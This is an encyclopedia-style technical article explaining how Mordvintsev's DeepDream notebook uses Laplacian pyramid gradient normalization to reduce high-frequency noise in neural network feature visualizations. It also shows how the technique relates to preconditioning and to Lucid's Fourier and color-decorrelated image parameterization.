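# Laplacian pyramid gradient normalization in DeepDream feature visualization

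## Feature visualization and the problem of high-frequency noise

Laplacian pyramid gradient normalization is a technique for making pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition neural network respond to. Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google, introduced it in a programming notebook in 2016. It splits each change an algorithm is about to make to a picture into coarse and fine detail, then gives each part the same strength so that fine-grained noise no longer obscures everything else. Mordvintsev's colleague Chris Olah later reinterpreted the technique, and their joint work on it influenced Lucid, an open-source library for making such pictures.

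Mordvintsev's notebook uses GoogLeNet, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. It does most of its computation in convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each grid is called a channel, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron, or unit. GoogLeNet's convolutional layers have tens to hundreds of channels each. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post about GoogLeNet's neurons, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

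Training sets the filters automatically, so nobody knows in advance what a given channel will respond to. One can collect the photographs that activate it most, but those photographs usually have several things in common. Feature visualization instead uses optimization to make a picture from the network itself. In *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), Audun Øygard, a programmer who made many early pictures of this kind, describes a unit whose top photographs showed dogs, while the picture made from the network showed mainly the markings on a dog's muzzle. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the standard account of the method, defends it on the ground that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

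### Gradient ascent on pixels

The procedure reverses the usual roles in training. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. One picks an activation *a*, starts from some image *x*, and repeats a single update:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The image gradient, ∂a/∂x, has one number for each color value of each pixel, giving the rate at which *a* would rise if that value increased slightly. The step size η is small because the gradient is accurate only near the current image.

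In 2018, the GitHub user izgzhen posted a copy of Mordvintsev's notebook as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which demonstrates the plain version. The program starts from a gray image of 224 by 224 pixels with a little random noise and runs 20 steps of gradient ascent on the average activation of channel 139 in one of the middle layers. Before each step, it divides the gradient by its standard deviation so that one step size works for every layer and network. It also reads the channel before the rectifier, which turns negative activations into zero. Otherwise, a channel that starts out negative would have a gradient of zero, and the image would never change.

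One can instead maximize a single neuron at one position, a whole layer, or the score of an output class such as "banana". Olah and his co-authors used whole channels for most of their pictures.

### DeepDream and the notebook

Feature visualization became famous through a related technique, DeepDream. Mordvintsev told the art blogger Jason Bailey that he woke from a nightmare, tried an idea at two in the morning for adding detail to a real image, and got details he had not expected. Bailey (2019) published the earliest results, from May 2015, in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka publicly presented the method in *Inceptionism* (2015) on 18 June, and released their code for the Caffe framework on 1 July in a post called *DeepDream* (2015).

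DeepDream starts from a photograph and raises the activity of an entire layer by maximizing the sum of its squared activations. The derivative of *a*² is 2*a* times the derivative of *a*, so each unit's influence on the image is proportional to how active the unit already is. This amplifies whatever the layer faintly detects. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes more like a bird, which activates the bird-related units more strongly on the next pass. Mordvintsev told Bailey that DeepDream images contain many dogs because 120 of the ImageNet categories are dog breeds.

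Channel visualization increases the activation of one channel, starting from near-blank noise, so nearly everything in the finished picture comes from the network. A DeepDream image mixes a photograph with many features, so it tells us little about any one of them. Mordvintsev's notebook contains both procedures but applies pyramid normalization only to the channel pictures. The function that reworks photographs uses the ordinary gradient, rescaled as a whole. The noise problem is less pressing there, perhaps because a photograph already has large shapes.

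The notebook came after the Caffe release. Olah and his co-authors, including Mordvintsev, date it to 2016. A public version could predate 2016 by a few weeks at most, because the notebook needs TensorFlow, which Google released in November 2015. Izgzhen's copy has no author's name, but bapoczos credits Mordvintsev in another copy, *deep-dream-tensorflow*, and says the notebook originally appeared among TensorFlow's own tutorials.

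### What plain ascent produces, and why

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness or color varies across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while hair and gravel have high ones. The highest frequency a digital image can hold occurs when pixel values alternate from each pixel to the next.

Plain gradient ascent produces mostly high frequencies. The chosen activation rises, often far beyond what any photograph causes, but the image fills with speckle and fine repeating patterns. Careful tuning of the step size does not fix this. With enough steps, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear, still under noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) lists the same symptoms from earlier work: extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of common motifs with no overall arrangement.

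These pictures resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Both come from following the gradient through the space of all possible pixel values, and photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. Training constrains how the network responds to photographs but puts little constraint on how it responds to other images.

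That explains why unnatural images can score well, but not why the unnatural part is so fine-grained. Olah and his co-authors point to the way these networks shrink their input. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of two moves two pixels at a time, so along any row, every second pixel falls under two placements of the filter and the pixels between them fall under one. A pixel's gradient is the sum over all the placements that cover it, so with equal weights it is twice as large at every second pixel. In two dimensions the result is a checkerboard. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a harsher effect because the whole gradient goes to the position of that value. GoogLeNet shrinks its input several times, and each reduction leaves its own grid in the gradient. They call this an important part of the cause and say they do not fully understand the rest.

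Yosinski and colleagues had earlier proposed a different mechanism. Natural images have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so low-frequency filters in a network's first layer activate more strongly. Averaged over ImageNet's validation images and four separately trained networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both kinds of information, the second layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. The gradient passes backward through those same weights, which would amplify its high frequencies before it reaches the pixels.

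Only the first half of this explanation was measured. The larger weights are inferred, and Yosinski and colleagues call the hypothesis tentative because it treats a filter's average activation as representative of its whole distribution. A real gradient could easily show the effects of both mechanisms. Strides and pooling should leave a regular grid whose spacing depends on the network's design, while unequal weights should produce a general excess of fine detail.

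### Earlier remedies and what they cost

A common approach was to clean up the image as it formed. Yosinski and colleagues write this as

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

where *r* is any operation that makes an image slightly more regular. In their experiments *r* could be a Gaussian blur, a general shrinking of pixel values toward zero, or the removal of pixels that contributed little. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had used a penalty with a similar effect to blurring, total variation, which subtracts from the objective an amount that grows with the differences between neighboring pixels.

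Blurring and total variation both suppress noise, but they also damage the picture. A blur multiplies each frequency in the image by a factor below one, which falls as the frequency rises. A sharp edge consists partly of high frequencies, so the outline of an eye fades along with the speckle around it. These methods also need tuning. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four after looking at the results. Most of their published pictures used a combination that blurs the image once every four steps. Some of the other regularizers, when applied too strongly, made the pictures harder to interpret or stopped the optimization from working.

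Øygard started with a wide blur and narrowed it as the picture developed, so that large shapes formed first and edges could sharpen later. The code produced pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *DeepDraw* describes it as an adaptation of Google's DeepDream release with changes by Kyle McDonald. In *deepdraw mixing classes*, a companion notebook, the blur narrows from a width of 2.5 pixels to about 0.3 over 500 iterations.

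Accounts differ on what Øygard blurred. In their article's timeline, Olah and his co-authors credit Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015. But the code in the companion notebook adds the unblurred gradient to the image and then blurs the image. Consistent with the code, Øygard in 2016 described blurring between iterations as a preference for smooth images, and called the technique much the same as the one in the earlier post on class pictures. That post came before *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), Øygard's follow-up of August 2015. An early version may have blurred the gradient instead, but on this evidence Øygard's method blurred the image.

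Mike Tyka, one of the DeepDream authors, replaced the Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016). An ordinary blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, weighting them only by distance. A bilateral filter also weights neighbors by their similarity to the pixel, so it averages little across a strong edge and preserves it. Olah and his co-authors consider this a slight improvement. The filter also preserves edges in high-contrast noise, because it cannot distinguish them from the edges of an object.

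Transformation robustness instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the channel after such changes can build up. This works well against checkerboard patterns because the grid in the gradient stays fixed relative to the network's input. If the image moves by a pixel between steps, the grid lands on different pixels each time and largely averages out. The original DeepDream code already used random shifts, or jitter. The 2017 article combines two rounds of jitter, of up to 16 and up to 8 pixels, with rotations of up to five degrees and scale changes of up to five percent.

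Olah and his co-authors write that even small transformations help a great deal, but work best alongside something that restrains high frequencies more generally. Mordvintsev's notebook supports the second point. Its intermediate version shifts the image at random before every step and works through several image sizes, from small to large, but Mordvintsev remarks that the results still consist mostly of high frequencies.

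Another approach adds a second model that has learned what real images look like. Anh Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used a generator network to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and optimized the numbers instead of the pixels. This approach gives the most photorealistic results, but a convincing dog's face may come from the generator rather than the network under study.

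### Changing the image or changing the gradient

Blurring the gradient has a different long-run effect from blurring the image. Suppose the blur halves the strength of a high-frequency pattern, and the gradient adds *g* to that strength at every step. If the program blurs the image at each step, it halves both the accumulated pattern and the new contribution, so the strength levels off at *g*. If it blurs only the gradient, each step adds *g*/2 and leaves the existing pattern intact, so the strength reaches 50*g* after 100 steps.

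Blurring the image therefore limits how strong fine detail can become, whether the detail is noise or a real edge, while blurring the gradient only slows its growth. Noise that changes direction from step to step will mostly cancel, but an edge that the gradient reinforces at every step can grow to full strength. For this reason, Olah and his co-authors doubt that blurring the gradient counts as regularization.

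Mordvintsev gave a more practical reason for working on the gradient. Blurring the image suppresses the high frequencies until the low ones catch up, which takes many iterations, so in the notebook he proposes boosting the low frequencies of the gradient directly.

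## How the notebook normalizes the gradient

Mordvintsev's notebook develops the technique in three functions, each modifying the one before. All three start from the same noisy gray image and maximize the same channel, so their pictures differ mainly because of how each function handles the gradient and image size.

### One image size, then three

The naive version runs 20 steps of plain gradient ascent at one image size, dividing the whole gradient by its standard deviation each time. In izgzhen's copy of the notebook, the starting pixel values lie between 100 and 101 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the step size is 1, so a typical pixel moves by about one unit per step. The program rescales the result to a fixed contrast before showing it, so the finished picture depends on the strength of coarse detail relative to fine detail, and here the fine detail dominates. *Representation Understanding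 via Activation Maximization* (2025) also reports noisy, high-frequency artifacts from optimizing pixels directly.

The multiscale version runs the ascent at three scales. It takes 10 steps at 224 pixels, enlarges the image 1.4 times to 313 pixels, takes 10 more steps, enlarges it again to 438 pixels, and takes the last 10. A pattern drawn at the first scale is nearly twice as wide by the third, but the network's filters still cover the same number of pixels, so the later steps fill the pattern in with smaller features.

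Large images can exhaust a graphics card's memory, because computing the gradient requires storing the activations of every layer. The notebook therefore cuts the image into tiles 512 pixels wide and computes a gradient for each tile separately. Tiling alone would leave visible seams at the tile boundaries, so the notebook shifts the image by a random distance before each step, wrapping pixels that leave one edge around to the opposite edge, and shifts the gradient back afterward. The boundaries then fall in different places each time. If a strip of 256 pixels or less is left over after the last full tile, it gets no gradient in that step, and the random shifts spread those gaps around too. At the default settings the image always fits in one tile, so tiling has no effect, but the shifts still help reduce checkerboard patterns.

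Using several sizes does not remove the noise. Enlarging the image stretches the existing speckle, so a pattern that repeats every two pixels at the first scale repeats about every four at the third. But each new scale adds 10 more steps along a gradient that is still mostly fine detail. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a teaching notebook that reuses Mordvintsev's code, describes a lot of unnatural high-frequency noise at this stage.

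### Splitting the gradient into bands

The third version keeps the rendering scales, tiles and shifts, and changes only how the program processes the gradient before adding it to the image. Mordvintsev needed a way to separate the low frequencies from the high ones so that he could strengthen the low ones directly.

The notebook uses the Laplacian pyramid, which *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code* (Burt and Adelson, 1983) introduced for compressing images. Neighboring pixels tend to be alike, so a blurred copy of an image predicts the original fairly well. The errors in that prediction take less space to store than the pixels do. Repeating the process on the blurred copy gives a series of error images, each holding coarser detail than the last. The gradient has the same layout as an image, so the procedure works on it too.

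The procedure needs two operations. The first, *reduce*, blurs its input and keeps every second pixel in each direction. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 5 by 5 block around it. The weights come from multiplying the row [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 by a column of the same numbers, so the central pixel gets a weight of 36/256 and each corner gets 1/256. Burt and Adelson described a family of such kernels in which the central number of the row determines the rest. Its two neighbors are always 1/4, and the two end numbers are set so that the row adds up to one. They found that a central value of 0.4 gave a shape especially close to a Gaussian, and the notebook uses a similar value, 6/16 or 0.375.

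The program has to blur before it discards pixels. Otherwise, some fine detail would reappear in the smaller copy as a false coarse pattern, called aliasing. Aliasing would be especially harmful here because the next stage amplifies the coarse levels.

The second operation, *expand*, doubles the width and height of its input. It inserts zeros between the pixels and spreads the known values into the gaps with the same kernel, multiplied by four because only a quarter of the pixels now come from the input. Expanding a reduced image gives a smooth, full-size approximation of the original, without the detail lost in the reduction.

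Let G₀ be the image gradient. The program computes

Gₖ₊₁ = reduce(Gₖ)

Lₖ = Gₖ − expand(Gₖ₊₁), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

L₄ = G₄

Each subtraction leaves the detail that one reduction removed. For a 224-pixel image, the five levels L₀ to L₄ measure 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 pixels across. The first four are frequency bands, and the last is the blurred remainder. The bands have soft boundaries and overlap a little. As the textbook chapter *Linear pyramids and wavelets* explains, each level is still an image, so it records roughly where its detail lies as well as how fine it is.

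The program rebuilds the gradient by expanding the remainder and adding L₃, then expanding the result and adding L₂, and so on down to L₀. If the levels are unchanged, this returns G₀ exactly, because each addition reverses one of the subtractions.

### Giving every band the same strength

The normalization takes place between the splitting and the rebuilding. For each level, the program computes the RMS over all its values and divides the level by it:

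sₖ = √(mean of Lₖ²)

L′ₖ = Lₖ / max(sₖ, 10⁻¹⁰)

It then rebuilds from the altered levels and adds the result to the image:

H₄ = L′₄

Hₖ = L′ₖ + expand(Hₖ₊₁), for k = 3, 2, 1, 0

x ← x + η · H₀

The step size η is again 1, and the floor of 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero. If all five divisors were equal, the rebuilt gradient would be the original divided by that number, much as in the first two versions, so the method does more than rescale the gradient only to the extent that the bands differ in strength.

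An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose the five levels are independent and have strengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, from finest to coarsest. Their energies, which are the squares of the strengths, then add up to 85.25.

| Width of level (pixels) | Detail repeats about every | Invented strength | Share of energy after one overall division | Share after normalizing each band |
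|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 2–4 pixels | 8 | 75.1% | 20% |
| 112 | 4–8 pixels | 4 | 18.8% | 20% |
| 56 | 8–16 pixels | 2 | 4.7% | 20% |
| 28 | 16–32 pixels | 1 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 14 | more than 32 pixels | 0.5 | 0.3% | 20% |

Dividing the whole gradient by a single number shrinks every pyramid level by the same factor, about 9.2, so three quarters of the energy stays in the finest level. Normalizing each level separately raises the coarsest level 16-fold relative to the finest.

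Dividing each level separately, rather than dividing the whole gradient once, raises the strength of the finest level from 0.87 to 1 and that of the coarsest from 0.05 to 1. The update therefore adds coarse structure much faster, but it also contains slightly more fine detail, so the method does not remove noise from the gradient. Because the picture is displayed at a fixed contrast, the added coarse structure makes the noise look weaker.

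The difference builds up over the 10 steps at each rendering scale. A broad shape that the gradient reinforces at every step reaches a strength of about 10, compared with about 0.5 under the overall division. Fine noise that changes direction at random at each step reaches only about 3, because the sum of independent contributions grows with the square root of their number.

The method is meant to give each band an equal share of the rebuilt gradient, but for real gradients the shares are only approximately equal. Neighboring bands overlap, and the blur in each expansion weakens the coarser levels by an amount that depends on their content.

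Mordvintsev calls the result a "nice smooth image" and says that it takes a few seconds on a graphics processor. Speed was useful because the network has 7,548 channels in 59 convolutional layers, and Mordvintsev published full galleries made with the method for GoogLeNet and for another classifier, VGG16. The notebook's only evidence of the improvement is its pictures. Still, the comparison between its second and third versions is fairly clean because both use the same channel, starting noise, image sizes and number of steps. The main uncontrolled difference is the total size of each step, which is about 2.2 times larger with pyramid normalization in the invented example.

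### Pyramid levels and rendering scales

The rendering scales are separate from the pyramid levels, though both involve images of several sizes. A rendering scale sets the size of the image that the network processes. The program finishes all 10 steps at one scale before moving to the next, which is 1.4 times larger. The pyramid splits only the gradient, after the network has computed it. Every step uses all five levels, each half the size of the one before. With the default settings, a full run builds 30 pyramids, one per step. At the largest rendering scale, the levels measure 438, 219, 110, 55 and 28 pixels.

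*Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* describes splitting the image with a pyramid and calculating a gradient at each scale, but its code computes one gradient and splits that. The terminology in MathWorks' *deepDreamImage*, a MATLAB function that uses the same technique, is also confusing because its "PyramidLevels" setting controls the number of rendering scales.

Changing the rendering scale gives the network a new image to process, so features can appear at sizes that were missing before. Laplacian pyramid normalization can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the gradient.

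### Practical limits

The program scales every level to the same strength, whether or not the level contains anything useful. If a level has a strength of 0.001, the program multiplies it by 1,000. The floor of 10⁻¹⁰ doesn't prevent this because it affects only levels that are practically zero. This could matter most in the network's early layers, where a channel may respond to a fine texture but barely respond to broad changes in brightness. About a fifth of each update still goes to those broad changes.

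The split is also coarse. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, trained a separate image generator for each level of a pyramid and kept splitting until the last level was at most 8 pixels across. Mordvintsev's default is four splits, regardless of image size. In a 224-pixel image, all patterns that repeat at intervals longer than about 32 pixels end up in the remainder and share one divisor, so normalization doesn't correct any imbalance between a shape 40 pixels wide and one 200 pixels wide. Increasing the number of splits, which is an adjustable setting, would separate them.

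Normalization also leaves the balance within each level unchanged. The pyramid separates detail by size, not direction, so a checkerboard artifact and the outline of an eye can fall in the same level and get the same multiplier. Only the random shifts help to distinguish them, by moving the artifact from step to step. Each level also uses a single RMS for all positions, so a very strong gradient in one corner sets the divisor for the whole level, and a weaker one elsewhere stays weak in comparison.

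Color has a similar problem. The program filters red, green and blue separately but computes a single RMS over all three. In photographs these colors mostly rise and fall together. If the gradient in some band mainly brightens or darkens all three at once, the normalized update does the same, and differences in hue remain faint. *Feature Visualization* deals with this correlation in a separate step.

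The program computes new divisors at every step without using earlier ones. Adam, the optimizer used for most pictures in *Feature Visualization*, instead keeps running averages of earlier gradients. Because the program keeps no such averages, a band whose gradient is briefly weak immediately gets a large multiplier, even if what remains in it is mostly noise. The updates also don't shrink as the image approaches a maximum, because the program rescales each band to a strength of 1 however small its gradient has become. The image therefore keeps changing until the program completes its fixed number of steps.

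### DeepDream without the pyramid

The notebook's DeepDream function doesn't use band normalization. It divides the whole gradient by its average absolute value and uses a step size of 1.5. However, it does split the photograph in a way that resembles a Laplacian pyramid. It shrinks the photograph three times by a factor of 1.4, saving the detail lost each time. It then runs 10 steps on the smallest version, enlarges the result, adds back the saved detail, and repeats this up to full size. The split preserves the photograph's detail during resizing but doesn't change the balance of frequencies in the gradient.

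TensorFlow's current DeepDream tutorial also works without pyramid normalization. It starts from a photograph of a Labrador, divides each gradient once by its standard deviation, and renders at five scales, each 1.3 times the size of the one before. The tutorial says its simplest version, which uses one scale, gives noisy output. It mentions a total variation penalty as a possible remedy, then presents several scales as a fix for the noise, the low resolution and the uniform pattern size. Several scales were not enough for Mordvintsev's channel pictures, which started from near-blank noise.

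Pyramid normalization has lasted longer in other software. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes* extends it to several channels at once, normalizing each channel's gradient separately and using masks to assign the channels to different parts of the picture. MathWorks has offered its MATLAB function since 2017, and the documentation's example settings match the notebook's three rendering scales, factor of 1.4 and 10 iterations. The documentation cites "DeepDreaming with TensorFlow" for an explanation, but the link leads to the current TensorFlow tutorial, which no longer includes the technique.

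## Why normalization works and how it led to Lucid's parameterization

Mordvintsev's notebook shows that balancing the frequency bands gives smoother pictures, but barely explains why changing only the gradient should help so much. In 2017, Olah explained it by treating the normalization as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis. A basis here is a set of patterns that add up, in the right amounts, to any image. *Feature Visualization* credits Olah with this idea and Mordvintsev with discovering that normalizing gradient frequencies had "a radical effect on visualizing neurons". The two then worked together to try several ways of parameterizing images. *Feature Visualization* describes this work on preconditioning as probably its biggest technical contribution.

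### The same objective in different coordinates

The path of gradient ascent depends on the coordinates that describe the image. Suppose the optimizer adjusts a list of numbers z instead of the pixels x, and a matrix A converts one into the other, so that x = Az. If g is the image gradient, the chain rule gives Aᵀg as the gradient for z. A step of size η along it changes the image by

Δx = η · AAᵀg

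Plain ascent on z therefore has the same effect as ascent on the pixels with the gradient multiplied by AAᵀ. This is preconditioning, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) points out that it is equivalent to changing the parameterization. If A is invertible, AAᵀg is zero only where g is zero, so preconditioning doesn't move the maxima.

*Feature Visualization* describes gradient blurring, a simple case, as ascent in a space where the high-frequency directions are longer, so the image moves along them more slowly. Pyramid normalization acts as an adaptive learning rate in the same space, because it recalculates each band's multiplier at every step.

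With the notebook's filters, the gradient still points uphill after normalization divides its bands by different numbers. The expand operation is four times the transpose of the reduce operation, so the whole normalization multiplies the gradient by a positive definite matrix. Such a matrix always turns a vector by less than 90 degrees, which means a small enough normalized step still raises the activation.

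Preconditioning leaves the maxima unchanged but can change which one the optimizer reaches. Each maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, and preconditioning can enlarge some basins and shrink others. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates this with two numbers, p and q, chosen to minimize (p² − 1)² + (q² − 1)². Each number has two equally good solutions, 1 and −1. Starting from p = 0.2 and q = −0.05, ordinary descent takes p to 1 and q to −1. The result changes if the optimizer keeps the same objective but adjusts u, v and a shared number c, where p = u + c and q = v + c. Near zero, q's own slope pushes it down with a relative strength of 0.1, half through v and half through c. But p's slope pushes c up with a strength of 0.2, so q crosses zero and both numbers end at 1.

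### Equal energy per band and natural images

*Feature Visualization* recommends coordinates that are uncorrelated and vary by equal amounts across natural images. Converting to such coordinates is called whitening. Pixels are a poor choice because neighboring pixels are usually similar. A Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, with a complex coefficient recording each wave's strength and position. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative positions, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. Dividing each coefficient by its typical size completes the whitening.

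Field (1987) measured those typical sizes in six photographs of natural scenes in England and Greece, chosen to exclude buildings and roads. The amplitude of the waves fell roughly as 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so their power (amplitude squared) fell roughly as 1/f².

A short calculation connects this to the pyramid. Plot every wave as a point whose coordinates are its horizontal and vertical frequencies. The waves between f and 2f form a ring with area

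π(2f)² − πf² = 3πf²

The points in a 2D Fourier transform are evenly spaced, so the number of coefficients in a band is proportional to f², and each band has four times as many as the next coarser one. Pyramid normalization gives every band roughly the same energy, so the energy per coefficient falls as 1/f² and the amplitude as 1/f. Mordvintsev's procedure therefore gives each update approximately the spectrum of a natural photograph, without using any measurements of photographs.

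Field derived the same relationship from viewing distance. Moving away from a scene shifts its detail to higher frequencies. If natural images have the same statistics at every distance, each band must have the same energy. This holds only on average, and he names a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions. *Nature in motion*, a study of human vision, reports that amplitude typically falls as 1/f raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.6, averaging about 1.2. At that average, each band has about 1.3 times the energy of the next finer one, so equal energy gives slightly more fine detail than the average photograph.

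### Lucid's Fourier parameterization

Lucid builds this spectrum into the coordinates. Its Lucid tutorial introduces the library as "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". By default, the optimizer adjusts Fourier coefficients z, which the library turns into an image by

x = F⁻¹(s(f) · z)

s(f) = 1 / max(f, 1/max(w, h))

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, w and h are the image's width and height in pixels, and f is in cycles per pixel. The maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero for the constant part of the image. In an image 128 pixels wide, s is 128 for a wave that crosses the image once and 2 for stripes that alternate at every pixel.

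ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted this code and kept two later stages. A matrix mixes the color channels, and a sigmoid function squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficients start as random numbers with the same spread at every frequency, so the initial noise already has a 1/f spectrum, unlike the pixel noise in Mordvintsev's notebook.

The effect of s depends on the optimizer. Let ĝ be the Fourier transform of the image gradient. Leaving aside constant factors and the color and sigmoid stages, the gradient for a coefficient is sĝ. Plain ascent changes that coefficient by ηsĝ, and converting back to the image multiplies by s again:

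change in the image at frequency f = η · s² · ĝ

This correction is much stronger than 1/f. In the 128-pixel picture, it strengthens the slowest wave by a factor of 4,096 relative to the pixel-wide stripes, whatever the gradient looks like.

Adam divides a running average of each coefficient's gradient by a running RMS of the same gradient. A coefficient whose gradient keeps pointing the same way therefore moves by about η per step, however large or small that gradient is. The first factor of s cancels, leaving

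change in the image at frequency f ≈ η · s

This falls as 1/f, so each update has about the same energy in every band, much as with the pyramid.

The Fourier transform would not achieve this without the scaling. In *Spectral Representations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rippel, Snoek and Adams trained a network's filters as unscaled Fourier coefficients. They note that plain gradient descent would have produced the same filters as ordinary training. They claim this for every invertible linear transformation, but it holds for those that preserve lengths up to a constant factor and not for all of them, as the factor s² shows. With Adam, which treats each coefficient separately, their networks converged two to five times faster.

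For images, Adam on unscaled coefficients would move every wave by about the same amount. The finest band has about three quarters of the coefficients, so it would get about three quarters of the energy. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* attributes the suppression of high-frequency noise to the Fourier formula, but writes the formula without s(f). With plain gradient ascent, leaving out s(f) would give the same result as optimizing the pixels directly.

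Lucid and the pyramid still differ in how finely they adjust the gradient. The pyramid uses one multiplier for a whole band, so if vertical stripes have a much stronger gradient than horizontal ones of the same width, that imbalance remains. In Lucid, Adam largely removes it by scaling each coefficient separately. This separate scaling extends to the lowest frequency, while the pyramid applies a single multiplier to everything in its blurred remainder.

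Adam also responds more slowly than the pyramid when a gradient weakens. It keeps dividing by the earlier, larger gradients for a while, so its steps shrink and it is less likely to amplify leftover noise.

### Decorrelated colors

A Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between colors. Lucid deals with these using a fixed matrix, which ryanholbrook labels as ImageNet statistics:

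| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Green | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Blue | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

The optimizer adjusts the three coordinates, and the matrix converts them to red, green and blue. Raising the first coordinate brightens all three colors. Raising the second increases red and decreases blue, and raising the third increases red and blue and decreases green. The matrix's columns have lengths of about 0.46, 0.13 and 0.06, which reflect how much each kind of variation occurs in the training photographs. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose gives the color covariances, which correspond to correlations of about 0.91 between red and green, 0.91 between green and blue, and 0.79 between red and blue.

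The code divides the whole matrix by the length of its longest column, so the columns then have lengths 1, 0.28 and 0.13. With Adam, all three coordinates move at about the same rate, so changes in hue are roughly 0.28 and 0.13 times as large as changes in brightness, even if the gradient for hue is very weak. Pyramid normalization does not make this correction.

*Feature Visualization* says the matrix comes from a Cholesky decomposition, which always produces a triangular matrix, with zeros on one side of the diagonal. But the matrix in Lucid's code is not triangular, and its name, color_correlation_svd_sqrt, refers to a square root obtained by singular value decomposition. A programmer noted the mismatch in an online question, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*.

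Both decompositions give a matrix A with the same product AAᵀ, so the choice between them would make no difference under plain gradient ascent. It matters with Adam, which equalizes the steps across the coordinates it is given. With a lower triangular A, the last coordinate would change only blue, whereas Lucid's coordinates correspond to brightness and two hue contrasts.

### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 for most of its images, optimizing Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colors. Each step also applies random shifts, rotations and scale changes, with 16 pixels of temporary padding to prevent artifacts at the edges. Mordvintsev's notebook uses 30 steps in total. A Lucid notebook on blending two neurons uses 512 steps to save time, and reports that longer runs give more saturated colors.

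The recipe has no blur or total variation penalty, and Lucid's standard examples use a single image size instead of three rendering scales. The authors report that images from the decorrelated version look much better and develop faster than those from ascent on pixels, but say that differences in settings make a really fair comparison difficult.

The code adds to that difficulty in two ways. The Lucid notebook that reproduces the article's comparisons turns on the Fourier transform and color decorrelation with a single setting, so it does not show how much each contributes. It also uses Adam for the pixel version, which moves every pixel by a similar amount, however strong its gradient is. This resembles steepest ascent where the size of a step is measured by its largest change to any pixel, which the article shows increases high frequencies. The pixel images may therefore be noisier than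 plain gradient ascent would make them.

### Faster ascent or different pictures?

Preconditioning might only speed up the ascent, in which case ordinary ascent on pixels could reach the same picture given enough steps. It might also act as a regularizer by leading the ascent to different maxima. Olah and his co-authors leave the question open. They report that ordinary ascent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is slow rather than stuck at a worse solution. But preconditioning still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other regularizers are turned off.

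The second observation is weaker than it looks because the program stops after a fixed number of steps. A method that develops broad shapes sooner will have relatively less fine detail at that point, even if both methods would eventually reach the same picture. One could run the pixel version until it stops improving, but the first observation suggests this could take impractically long.

Activation scores from the Lucid tutorial give some support to the speed explanation. After 512 steps on the same channel, a single run with pixels scored 809, and a single run with Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colors scored 1,191, which is 47 percent higher. Random variation alone probably does not explain the gap, because three runs on a different channel, at the default settings across two Lucid notebooks, ended between 1,151 and 1,281. Transformation robustness lowers the score. Removing the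 transformations for the second channel raised it to 2,420. A regularizer usually lowers the activation to get a more natural image, whereas preconditioning raised it.

Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014) worked on a related problem in *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*. They were training small filters on photographs, and low frequencies dominated the gradient because they dominate photographs. Preconditioning the gradient by dividing it by the average image spectrum made training at least ten times faster without affecting the final result. But different starting points led to similar filters anyway, so preconditioning had little room to change the result. Channel visualizations have a new layout every time, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes, so preconditioning could change the outcome more.

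The claim that normalization speeds up ascent is therefore better supported than the claim that it leads to different maxima, which rests mainly on theory. The distinction matters little to someone using a fixed number of steps, because faster growth of broad shapes already makes the picture less noisy.

### Style transfer

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* applies the same coordinates to style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The program optimizes an image so that its activations match the photograph's at each position and the painting's in overall pattern. Almost everyone used versions of the VGG network because other networks gave poor results.

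One explanation was that VGG's large size lets it keep visual information that other networks discard. Another was that other networks shrink their input too much and lose information about position. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient also made the optimization harder. They optimized a scaled Fourier transform of the image instead of its pixels, and got appealing results from a network that had not produced them otherwise.

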